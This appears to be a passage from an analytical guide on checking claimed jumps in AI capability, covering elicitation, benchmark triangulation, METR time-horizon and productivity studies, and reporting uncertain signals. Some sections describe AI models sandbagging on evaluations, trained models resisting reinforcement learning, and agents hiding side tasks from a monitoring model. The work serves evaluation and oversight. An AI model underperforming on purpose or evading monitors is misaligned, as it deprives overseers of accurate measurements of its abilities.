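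According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model frequently said it was being tested. But a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily hold back, and students usually try harder when they know they are taking an exam. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

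It also describes an experiment on steering, or adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used steering to make it behave in tests as it did with real users. This is useful evidence that steering can remove a known reaction to tests, but weaker evidence about hidden abilities, because the experiment changed how the model behaved rather than how well it could solve a problem.

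Evaluators can get more reassurance from developers. For GPT-5, METR combined its AI review of the model's reasoning with OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist, and became more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. Evaluators without such access can present the same tasks in both an obvious test format and a realistic one. A large difference in scores would need an explanation, but a small difference wouldn't prove that the model had failed to recognise the test.

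### When a low score limits the risk

A low score puts an upper limit on the risk from a model only if the evaluator elicited at least as much capability as the model will show in use. People might get more out of the model than the evaluator did, or the model might do better in use than it did on the test. Ruling out each possibility requires a different argument.

An evaluator can use a red team, a group that plays the part of attackers, to stand in for real ones. This works if the team has at least as much skill, time and money as the attackers the evaluator is worried about. A hundred full-time specialists probably outmatch a lone attacker, but not everyone on the internet. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict access if the score rises. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't take it back when someone invents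 a better scaffold.

For a model that might hold back, the evaluator can fine-tune it on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. A low score then sets an upper limit if three premises hold:

1. If the model would hold back on the final tasks, it also does so on the training tasks.
2. The training rewards performance at least as good as the model could achieve in use.
3. The training succeeds in removing the underperformance, and the change carries over to the final tasks.

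The first premise is weak when there are few tasks or they differ greatly. Suppose an evaluator splits ten varied tasks evenly at random, and the model holds back on only one. That task has a 50% chance of being in the final set, where the training may not affect the model's performance on it. Adding tasks of each important kind helps, because each kind can then appear in both sets.

The second premise fails when the demonstrators are less capable than the model, or when graders can't recognise its best work. As models improve, they are more likely to exceed their demonstrators, and some may do best with methods that no person would use. In open-ended research, there may be no good demonstrations to copy and no quick way to judge the results.

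The third premise may fail because the training is too short or because reinforcement learning finds too few successes to strengthen. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) also showed that specially trained models could resist reinforcement learning on some biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones.

An evaluator who can't defend all three premises can instead argue that the model isn't sandbagging. The evidence might be that the model can't devise a plausible way to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. This argument is most convincing for weak models and familiar skills. For a new skill, nobody knows what scores to expect, so a score lowered by sandbagging may look normal.

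METR suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model. If evaluators who don't know the password fail to recover the hidden ability, they shouldn't trust the procedure to rule out such abilities in other models. Success is less conclusive, because another model might underperform in a way that password-locking doesn't imitate. Researchers also can't build this check for an ability that nobody knows how to elicit, because they would have no full score for comparison.

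### What a well-elicited failure supports

Suppose a team spends November 2026 testing a model that doesn't refuse requests. The team gives the model a command line and a browser, fine-tunes it on 200 good demonstrations, and allows 10 million tokens per attempt. Scores on the development tasks stop rising well before that limit, and the model fails all 60 held-out tasks. The team can conclude that, with these methods and this budget, the model's success rate on such tasks was probably below 5% in November 2026, but not that the model will never be able to do them.

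METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally to let another team try. If a second team raised the same model's success rate to 15% within a week, the first team's result would no longer be a safe upper bound for what users could do. A monitor should then recheck other models that the first team had judged incapable by the same method. Even without a second team, the evaluators should repeat the test when a better scaffold appears, when attempts become much cheaper, or when the developer lets users fine-tune the model.

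## Triangulation checks for an apparent jump

Each check so far tests for one known kind of fault, so a monitor who has run them all may still have missed something. The last step is triangulation, which means testing what remains of the claim with several kinds of evidence that would fail for different reasons.

More benchmarks of the same kind can't confirm that an apparent jump is real. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor by about 10 points on each of five programming benchmarks, all of which take their tasks from popular open-source projects and grade answers with software tests. If the developer trained the new model heavily on those projects, that alone could have raised all five scores.

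The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. If each benchmark measures a gain with a standard error of σ, and the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, the average over *n* benchmarks has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With a σ of 6 points and independent errors, averaging four benchmarks reduces the standard error to 3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four benchmarks reduce it only to 4.7 points and forty to 4.3. Adding more can't reduce it below 4.2, which is what two benchmarks with independent errors would give.

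Nobody knows these correlations exactly, but a monitor can list what each test depends on (the source of the tasks, the grader, the scaffold, the metric and the organisation that ran it) and look for tests that share few of these dependencies.

### What each check rules out

| Check | What it rules out if the gain remains | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun by an outside party | Selective reporting and mistakes in the developer's set-up | Leaked or faulty tasks, because the questions are the same |
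| Fresh private tasks | Memorised answers | Faulty graders and cheating |
| Another metric | A jump made by the scoring rule | Anything that affected the outputs themselves |
| Other benchmarks of the same skill | Faults peculiar to one set of tasks | Faults they share, and training aimed at that style of test |
| Transcript reading | Visible cheating and broken tools | Cheating that the reviewers don't recognise |
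| Direct comparison with people | Wrong estimates of how hard the tasks are for people | People who had too little time, practice or motivation |
| Trial of real work | A gain that exists only on tests | Unrepresentative workers or tasks, and small samples |
| Result that anyone can verify | Grading errors and, for an open problem, leaked answers | A lucky success among thousands of attempts, or a lot of human help |

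An outside party is most useful when it can publish what it finds. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to the company and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers can't check the reasoning behind those conclusions.

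Transcript reading can become less reliable when a monitor most needs it, because a reviewer that worked well on the last model's transcripts may miss more if the new model really is much stronger. METR gave agents a hidden side task along with tasks from its usual suite and had a second model check for signs of it. The detection rate depended on how strong the second model was relative to the agent.

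The last row of the table includes machine-checked proofs, in which a program called a proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, the proof is valid, however the model found it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians intended. If the theorem was an open problem, there was no published answer for the model to memorise, although the model may have drawn on partial results.

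A proof like this is excellent evidence against a miss, since one verified success refutes the claim that a model can't do something. It is weaker evidence of a jump, because the previous model might have found the same proof with as many attempts and the same expert hints. The monitor should therefore give both models the same open problems and the same budget.

### Combining the results

Bayes' rule can combine checks of different strength. Each check has a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of its result if the gain is real divided by the chance of that result if it isn't. Multiplying the prior odds that the gain is real by these ratios gives the new odds.

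The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer announces that its new model is far better at programming than the last one. Before running any checks, a monitor thinks there is a 30% chance of a real gain of that size, which means odds of 3 to 7. The monitor then plans three checks:

| Check | Passes if the gain is real | Passes if it isn't | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
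| Fresh private tasks | 90% | 15% | 6 | 0.12 |
| Another programming benchmark | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |
| Trial of real work | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |

If the claim passes all three, the odds are

$$\frac{3}{7} \times 6 \times 2 \times 3 \approx 15.4$$

or a probability of about 94%.

This calculation assumes that the checks' errors are independent. They would not be if the monitor learned that the other benchmark uses the same lax grader as the private tasks. A false gain that the grader accepted once would be accepted again, so the second pass would add no evidence and its ratio would be 1 instead of 2. The odds would then be 7.7 and the probability about 89%, which almost doubles the chance of being wrong, from 6% to 11%.

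How much a failed check lowers the probability that a gain is real depends on how often real gains fail that check, so simply counting passes can hide large differences. If the claim fails on the fresh tasks but passes the other two checks, the probability drops to 23%, below where it started. If it fails only the trial of real work, the probability is still 72%, because real gains fail such trials 40% of the time in this example.

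Some failed checks are only weak evidence against a gain. If two models each take 50 tasks, a real rise from 60% to 70% will be statistically significant only about 18% of the time. A monitor who finds no significant difference should multiply the odds that the gain is real by about 0.86, which barely changes them. Before giving weight to a failed check, the monitor should work out how likely the check was to detect a real gain.

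The ratios are the weakest part of the method, since nobody has a long record of jumps that later proved real or false to estimate them from. Halving all three lowers the result from 94% to 66%. If the conclusion changes that easily with the ratios, the monitor needs another kind of evidence more than better estimates of them.

### Combined indices

A combined index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Such indices let analysts compare models tested on different benchmarks and track progress for years after scores on any single benchmark have reached their ceiling.

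Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how the group built one such index from several mathematics benchmarks, using item response theory. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the results at once produces an ability for every model, including models that never took the same test.

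Averaging over many tests removes much of the random error but none of the error that the tests share. It can also make a narrow gain look general. Suppose an index is the plain average of 30 maths and programming tests and 10 tests of other skills. If a new model gains 10 points on each of the 30 and nothing on the others, the index rises by 7.5 points. A reader who sees only the index can't distinguish this from a 7.5-point gain on every test.

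In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI found this kind of pattern when it looked for acceleration in four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and tested how well each predicted later results, mainly over the next six months.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for models that reason before they answer and one for those that don't. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The conclusion held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that kept frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

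WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, which isn't the kind of work developers had been training models for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Their agreement is good evidence that progress sped up in those fields, but weak evidence about other skills.

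An index can also hide which developer produced a change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that when ECI is split by company, the 2024 acceleration appears for OpenAI's models but not for Anthropic's. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Many people attributed this to AI agents helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist attributes it to Anthropic getting the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. Data from single companies are sparse, but anyone who treats a bend in an index as evidence for a particular cause should at least split it by company first.

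### When different measures disagree

Pretraining loss is a good candidate for triangulation because it doesn't depend on the graders, scaffolds or prompts that can distort a benchmark. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

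Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the factor ranges from about four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend. Neither ECI nor METR's combined index, MCI, shows such a break in early 2026.

Pretraining loss and ECI scores can disagree without either being wrong. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, found that this stage had greatly raised Anthropic's ECI scores while barely changing the loss. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores when the loss hardly moves, and a lack of progress can hold them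 back when the loss falls quickly.

METR presents this as a hypothesis to explain the disagreement after the fact. A faster fall in loss is strong evidence about one stage of training at one company, but a monitor should not treat it as a passed or failed check on a claim about what finished models can do.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR's update by Kinniment and colleagues contains several of these kinds of evidence. METR needed harder tasks because its old suite of 228 had become almost too easy for models, and only 31 of those tasks took people eight hours or more. The new suite has much longer tasks with checkable answers and some open-ended tasks whose results people have to judge.

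On the checkable tasks, the best public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same progress as reaching a full working week. The two descriptions are compatible. If the fitted curve has β = 1, for example, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes about 40% of 40-hour tasks.

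**Agreement between the suites.** The old suite gave a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months. Across the two suites, the horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is roughly 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This agreement shows that the trend didn't come from just a few tasks in the old suite. It doesn't settle the trend's exact speed, which matters to forecasters because doubling every 4.3 months means growing sevenfold in a year, whereas doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold.

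The suites also share some possible faults. The same organisation built both with the same method, and computers can check most of the answers. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If the errors in these estimates differ between short and long tasks, they could distort the doubling time. Suppose METR timed the one-hour tasks correctly but the 27-hour tasks actually take 13.5 hours. The horizon would then have doubled 3.75 times in 20 months, or once every 5.3 months.

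**Comparison with people.** METR also compared models directly with skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually matched or beat them. This comparison doesn't use estimated task lengths or a fitted curve, so it would still hold if errors in those made the time horizon wrong. The result does depend on how well the people knew the problem and how long they had.

The update includes its own robustness checks, and outside reanalyses by ErnestScribbler and Fithian broadly support METR's earlier results. Both reanalyses used METR's results, so they could expose mistakes in the statistics but not in the tasks or the grading. They also don't cover the tasks METR has added since.

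Results are weaker on tasks that need judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the evaluations. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". The two statements are somewhat at odds, and the rating is probably the better guide to the trend.

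Faisal concludes that AI is improving far more slowly at work that can't be checked automatically. The evidence shows that models are worse at such work, but not how fast they are improving at it. There are only a few of these tasks, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be compared in size with a doubling of the time horizon.

The update is therefore evidence that AI has made a real and rapid gain on long technical tasks with checkable answers. It is much weaker evidence that AI has improved equally fast at choosing research directions or judging arguments.

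### Trials of real work

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer, according to a later update (METR, 2026). Models were already fixing many of the open-source bugs in SWE-bench Verified, which had suggested that AI would save time.

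The interval almost reaches zero, so the trial was only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but much stronger evidence that AI wasn't saving them a lot of time. The benchmark scores could still be accurate, because the trial measured something else. SWE-bench counts a fix if it passes the tests, however long a person would then need to review it. The developers had to meet their own projects' standards, in code they knew well. METR has since found that many fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the projects they were written for.

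In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Since both intervals include zero, these results alone don't establish a speed-up.

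METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit had dropped out. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

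In an invented example, a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. The trial will measure an average saving of 18.5% if the developer submits all 100 tasks, but only 5% if the developer keeps back the 30 that would be painful to do without AI.

An outside reanalysis offers some support for METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks developers held back were even more suitable for AI, leaving them out would have lowered the estimate. The highest estimate for any one developer was a 25% speed-up, but the highest of 57 estimates is probably partly due to luck.

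Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some also produced better documentation or more tests in one condition than in the other. METR's February 2026 progress report says that the data suggest newer models cause "material acceleration". The fuller account is more cautious and calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the increase, and the intervals support that caution.

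METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

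This is close to what a monitor needs to check a jump between two models, because only the model differs and the result is useful work. But the pilot had only one task, and a script's running time is easy to measure. The pilot is therefore better evidence about the kind of work where benchmarks already show large gains than about work that requires judgement.

### What companies see in their own work

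Developers' internal records also provide evidence, and the tasks in them aren't chosen for being easy to grade. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured coding agents' effect on the company's research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

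Naam (2026) uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates the time horizon for real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

The gap is important, but those multiples probably overstate it. Naam's comparison gets its benchmark figures by converting ECI scores into time horizons, not from METR's measurements, and the conversion adds another source of error. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as assigned, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks employees give a model are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, this would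 cut the 80% horizon to 15 minutes but the 50% horizon only to 2.8 hours.

At the 50% level, the difference looks smaller. OpenAI's agents complete just under half of the tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is crude because the models and the ways of timing tasks differ, but a tenfold gap is too large to ignore. Anyone who used METR's horizon to predict how much office work an AI agent could take over would probably overestimate it.

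### Running the checks and reading the pattern

A monitor who has already matched the test conditions can organise the remaining work as follows.

1. Write down the claim, including the skill and the size of the gain. "Scores rose by 12 points on this benchmark" and "the model is better at programming" need different evidence.
2. List the tasks, grader, scaffold, metric and evaluator behind each piece of evidence. Results that could share an error should count as one piece.
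3. Pick the checks that cover the most plausible remaining errors. For an important claim, at least one should be fresh private tasks, and at least one should involve people or real work.
4. Decide before seeing the results what would count as a pass, and estimate how often a real gain and a false one would pass.
5. Give the previous model the same checks. If both models do equally well on the fresh tasks, there is no gain to explain, however high the scores are.
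6. Multiply the odds using a high and a low value for each uncertain ratio.
7. Investigate any failure before accepting it. The tasks may have been too few, or the model may have lacked a tool.

The pattern of results usually matters more than the final percentage:

| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The gain remains on fresh tasks and in an outside rerun, the transcripts show honest work, and people get more done with the new model | Real, for the kinds of work tested |
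| The gain remains on fresh tasks of one kind but is small or absent on other kinds that could have shown it | Real but narrow |
| The gain is large on checkable tasks, and trials of real work are too small or biased to settle the matter | Real on tests, with an unknown effect on work |
| The gain disappears on fresh tasks of equal difficulty, or when the evaluator removes cheating or restores the old conditions | False, or much smaller than it looked |
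| Several similar benchmarks rose, and nobody has run any other kind of check | Not yet established |

By these rules, the gains in METR's update are real for long technical tasks with checkable answers, but it is unclear how far they extend to other tasks. The models in the 2025 trial could fix many software problems by themselves, but they didn't make the experienced developers in the trial faster. The claim of large time savings was therefore false for that group, even though the capability was real.

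A narrow gain can still be enough for some decisions. A model that improves only at finding security flaws may need new safeguards. But an employer deciding whether to replace a team also has to know how well the model does the rest of the team's work.

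## Reporting a signal that the checks cannot settle

A monitor who has run every practical check may still not know whether a gain is real or how large it is. Regulators and developers have to act anyway, so the monitor should publish how capable the model might be and how uncertain that estimate is, rather than just a single best guess or "inconclusive".

### Two estimates and their assumptions

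A useful report gives a lower estimate, an upper estimate, the assumptions behind each and the result that would change them. A report that states only which side of a threshold the best guess falls on leaves out most of this. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described AI's speed-up of its research as significant but short of a doubling, which is a threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

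Whether a measured gain is close to a threshold can depend more on an assumption than on the measurement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos put the overall speed-up "well short of" 2, as METR (2026) notes. Anthropic also estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this conversion from productivity to progress. If the observed gain was fourfold, Anthropic's estimate implies that staff would have to become about 40 times as productive to double progress, whereas Redwood Research guesses that speeding up their work fivefold would be enough.

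### A model report

In this invented example, a developer has promised stronger safeguards if a model can solve half of a set of security exercises.

> **Security skills of Tern 2, tested 5–23 October 2026**
>
> Tern 2 solves between 40% and 65% of 120 private exercises in breaking into network equipment. Its predecessor, Tern 1, solves between 25% and 35% under the same conditions. The team can't yet tell whether Tern 2 has reached the 50% threshold. The lower estimate (48 exercises) counts as failures the 12 exercises on which Tern 2 is suspected of cheating and the 18 on which it refused or its tools crashed. The upper estimate (78 exercises) counts all 30 as successes. Chance could move either estimate by about 9 points. Both estimates apply to a user who can't fine-tune the model and uses at most 5 million tokens per attempt. Someone with more resources might exceed the upper estimate.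 By 20 November the team will rerun the 30 disputed exercises with the loophole closed, the tools repaired and refusals removed. If Tern 2 solves 12 or more, its measured success rate will be at least 50%. Until then, the developer should apply the stronger safeguards. This report expires on 31 January 2027, or sooner if a better scaffold appears.

The gain over Tern 1 also has a range. It is 15 points (40 − 25) if the disputed exercises were real failures for both models, and 30 points (65 − 35) if they were hidden successes for both. But if they were real failures for Tern 2 and hidden successes for Tern 1, the gain is only 5 points (40 − 35), which chance could explain.

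### Acting before the answer is clear

The case for safeguards in the Tern report can hold even if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 50%. If missing a real danger would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, safeguards are worth applying whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

Developers can also allow for future elicitation gains by leaving a safety margin. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model's effective training computation was at most one-sixth of the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues estimated a ninefold gain from prompting and a twentyfold gain from tools, both of which exceed that sixfold margin. Some of those gains are now built into models, but the margin still has to cover techniques that people invent after the test.

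Early-warning tests use an alert threshold set below the critical level. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

The main example of a precaution taken without proof of danger is Anthropic's activation of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. In one small trial, people writing plans for acquiring biological weapons scored 63%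 on average with Opus 4 and 25% without it. The difference was large enough to worry Anthropic, but a good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

The protections included classifiers that blocked dangerous answers in real time and more than 100 security controls, some of them to make the model's parameters harder to steal. Anthropic aimed the blocking narrowly at these weapons, which limited the disruption to other users if the alarm was false. It also said it might relax the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, without these protections.

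I think this was the right decision on the evidence, because the protections were a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. But a rule that triggers whenever a developer can't prove a model lacks an ability becomes less informative as tests get too easy. Eventually every new model triggers it, dangerous or not.

### How current frameworks treat doubt

In July 2025, OpenAI also took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the company's definition of that level. Its system card for GPT-5.6 says that OpenAI is "treating" all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that none reaches High in self-improvement. The card shows how scores change with reasoning effort, which helps readers see whether more reasoning would still raise a score,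 but not whether a better scaffold or fine-tuning would.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy builds doubt into its definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to more computation or other inputs.

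"Expects" and "plausibly" both allow the company to act before it has proof. The baseline is more open to dispute. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year on average, and by 18 at its fastest sustained rate, and now rises by 30. Progress is 2 times the average but only 1.7 times the fastest rate, so whether the company has crossed the threshold depends on which baseline is used.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

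### The shortage of tests that show absence

Some evaluators argue that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. A test can provide evidence that models lack a capability only if they still fail it, and writing harder tests is getting slower and more expensive. GPQA cost about $100,000, which many academics found shocking in 2024. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

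The cost depends on hourly pay and on how many people succeed. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first productivity trial, 3,200 hours would cost $480,000. If half the attempts failed and the evaluators needed two successes per task, the cost would be about $960,000.

Even these tasks would now be too short. METR's November 2026 update put the best public models' 50% horizon at up to 27 hours, so on a standard curve they would complete nearly half of these tasks. They would complete only about 9% of tasks ten times as long as that horizon, but timing two people on each of 50 such 270-hour tasks would take 27,000 hours and cost about $4 million at $150 an hour. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would complete half of the 270-hour tasks within a year.

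Evaluators can test models on unsolved problems or on real work that needs doing anyway. Both methods can reveal new abilities, but a model that fails an unsolved maths problem may still be able to help an attacker. Trials with people measure effects more directly, but they can take months, and the developer may have a newer model by then.

A faster option is to ask staff. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the maximum score on Anthropic's tests for automating research, so the company relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers to conclude that the model couldn't replace an entry-level colleague. METR (2026) judged that the cited survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, the company's next report still rated this risk as low,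 but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that policymakers should watch the slope of the trend, since it hardly matters whether a model's time horizon is 12 or 16 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that difference is less than two months of progress. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans about 16 months of progress. The slope is enough for a forecaster, but a regulator deciding whether a model needs safeguards today also needs to know that model's time horizon.

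A harder problem is that tests may fail to rule out an ability because the model has it. More spending can't solve this, because no accurate test would show that the ability is absent. Developers therefore need to decide in advance what they will do when they can't rule out an ability, instead of waiting for a better test.

### When the evidence is redacted

Another alternative to benchmarks is an outside review of a company's private data. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. METR worked from records and interviews, and didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

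Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. They attributed roughly 80% of that acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

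Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, though METR was free to say where its findings depended on it. The largest piece of public evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis of the index | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions about the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

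The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration but can't establish that progress has doubled. The estimated speed-up also depends on the start date chosen for the faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's index from the time of Mythos Preview, got a speed-up of 1.86 times when the trend began at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times when it began at Opus 4.6, though the second figure came from only two months of progress.

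A reader can accept "about twice as fast" as the judgement of people who saw more than the reader did. METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access. These disclosures make its judgement more credible, but they don't let anyone check it.

The finding that no clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration deserves less weight. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers it significant, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. Releasing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

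Outsiders can still test METR's conclusion against later results. If Anthropic's index used to rise by about 15.5 points a year, as the outside analysis estimated, it would rise by about 15 points in six months at double that rate and about 8 at the old rate. But a slower rise in public scores would be only weak evidence against the conclusion, because Anthropic could keep its best models internal.

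In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) replies that some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Both concerns are legitimate, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of what is too sensitive to publish. A regulator with access to the full report could check whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion.

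Readers also need to know who could block publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. That is reassuring about this review, but the public may never learn about reviews that a company vetoes.

### Revising or withdrawing a signal

A monitor should revise a published signal when an error, a new test or better elicitation moves either estimate enough to affect a decision. Withdrawal is appropriate when the evidence no longer supports any useful estimate, as when OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The model may still have improved when a claimed gain is withdrawn, but nobody has established that it did.

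The correction belongs at the top of the original report, with the date, the old and new figures, the reason for the change and the decisions it affects. Readers should still be able to find the old version. When METR updated its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it kept the original text public too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has a change log and dates for its later additions.

Anthropic also revised a past rating for chemical and biological risk after disclosing that one of its classifiers had a gap for eleven months. The outside commentary on its August report called the change "quiet". People who relied on the old rating may miss a quiet correction, so the monitor should notify them directly.

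For Tern 2, a correction could read:

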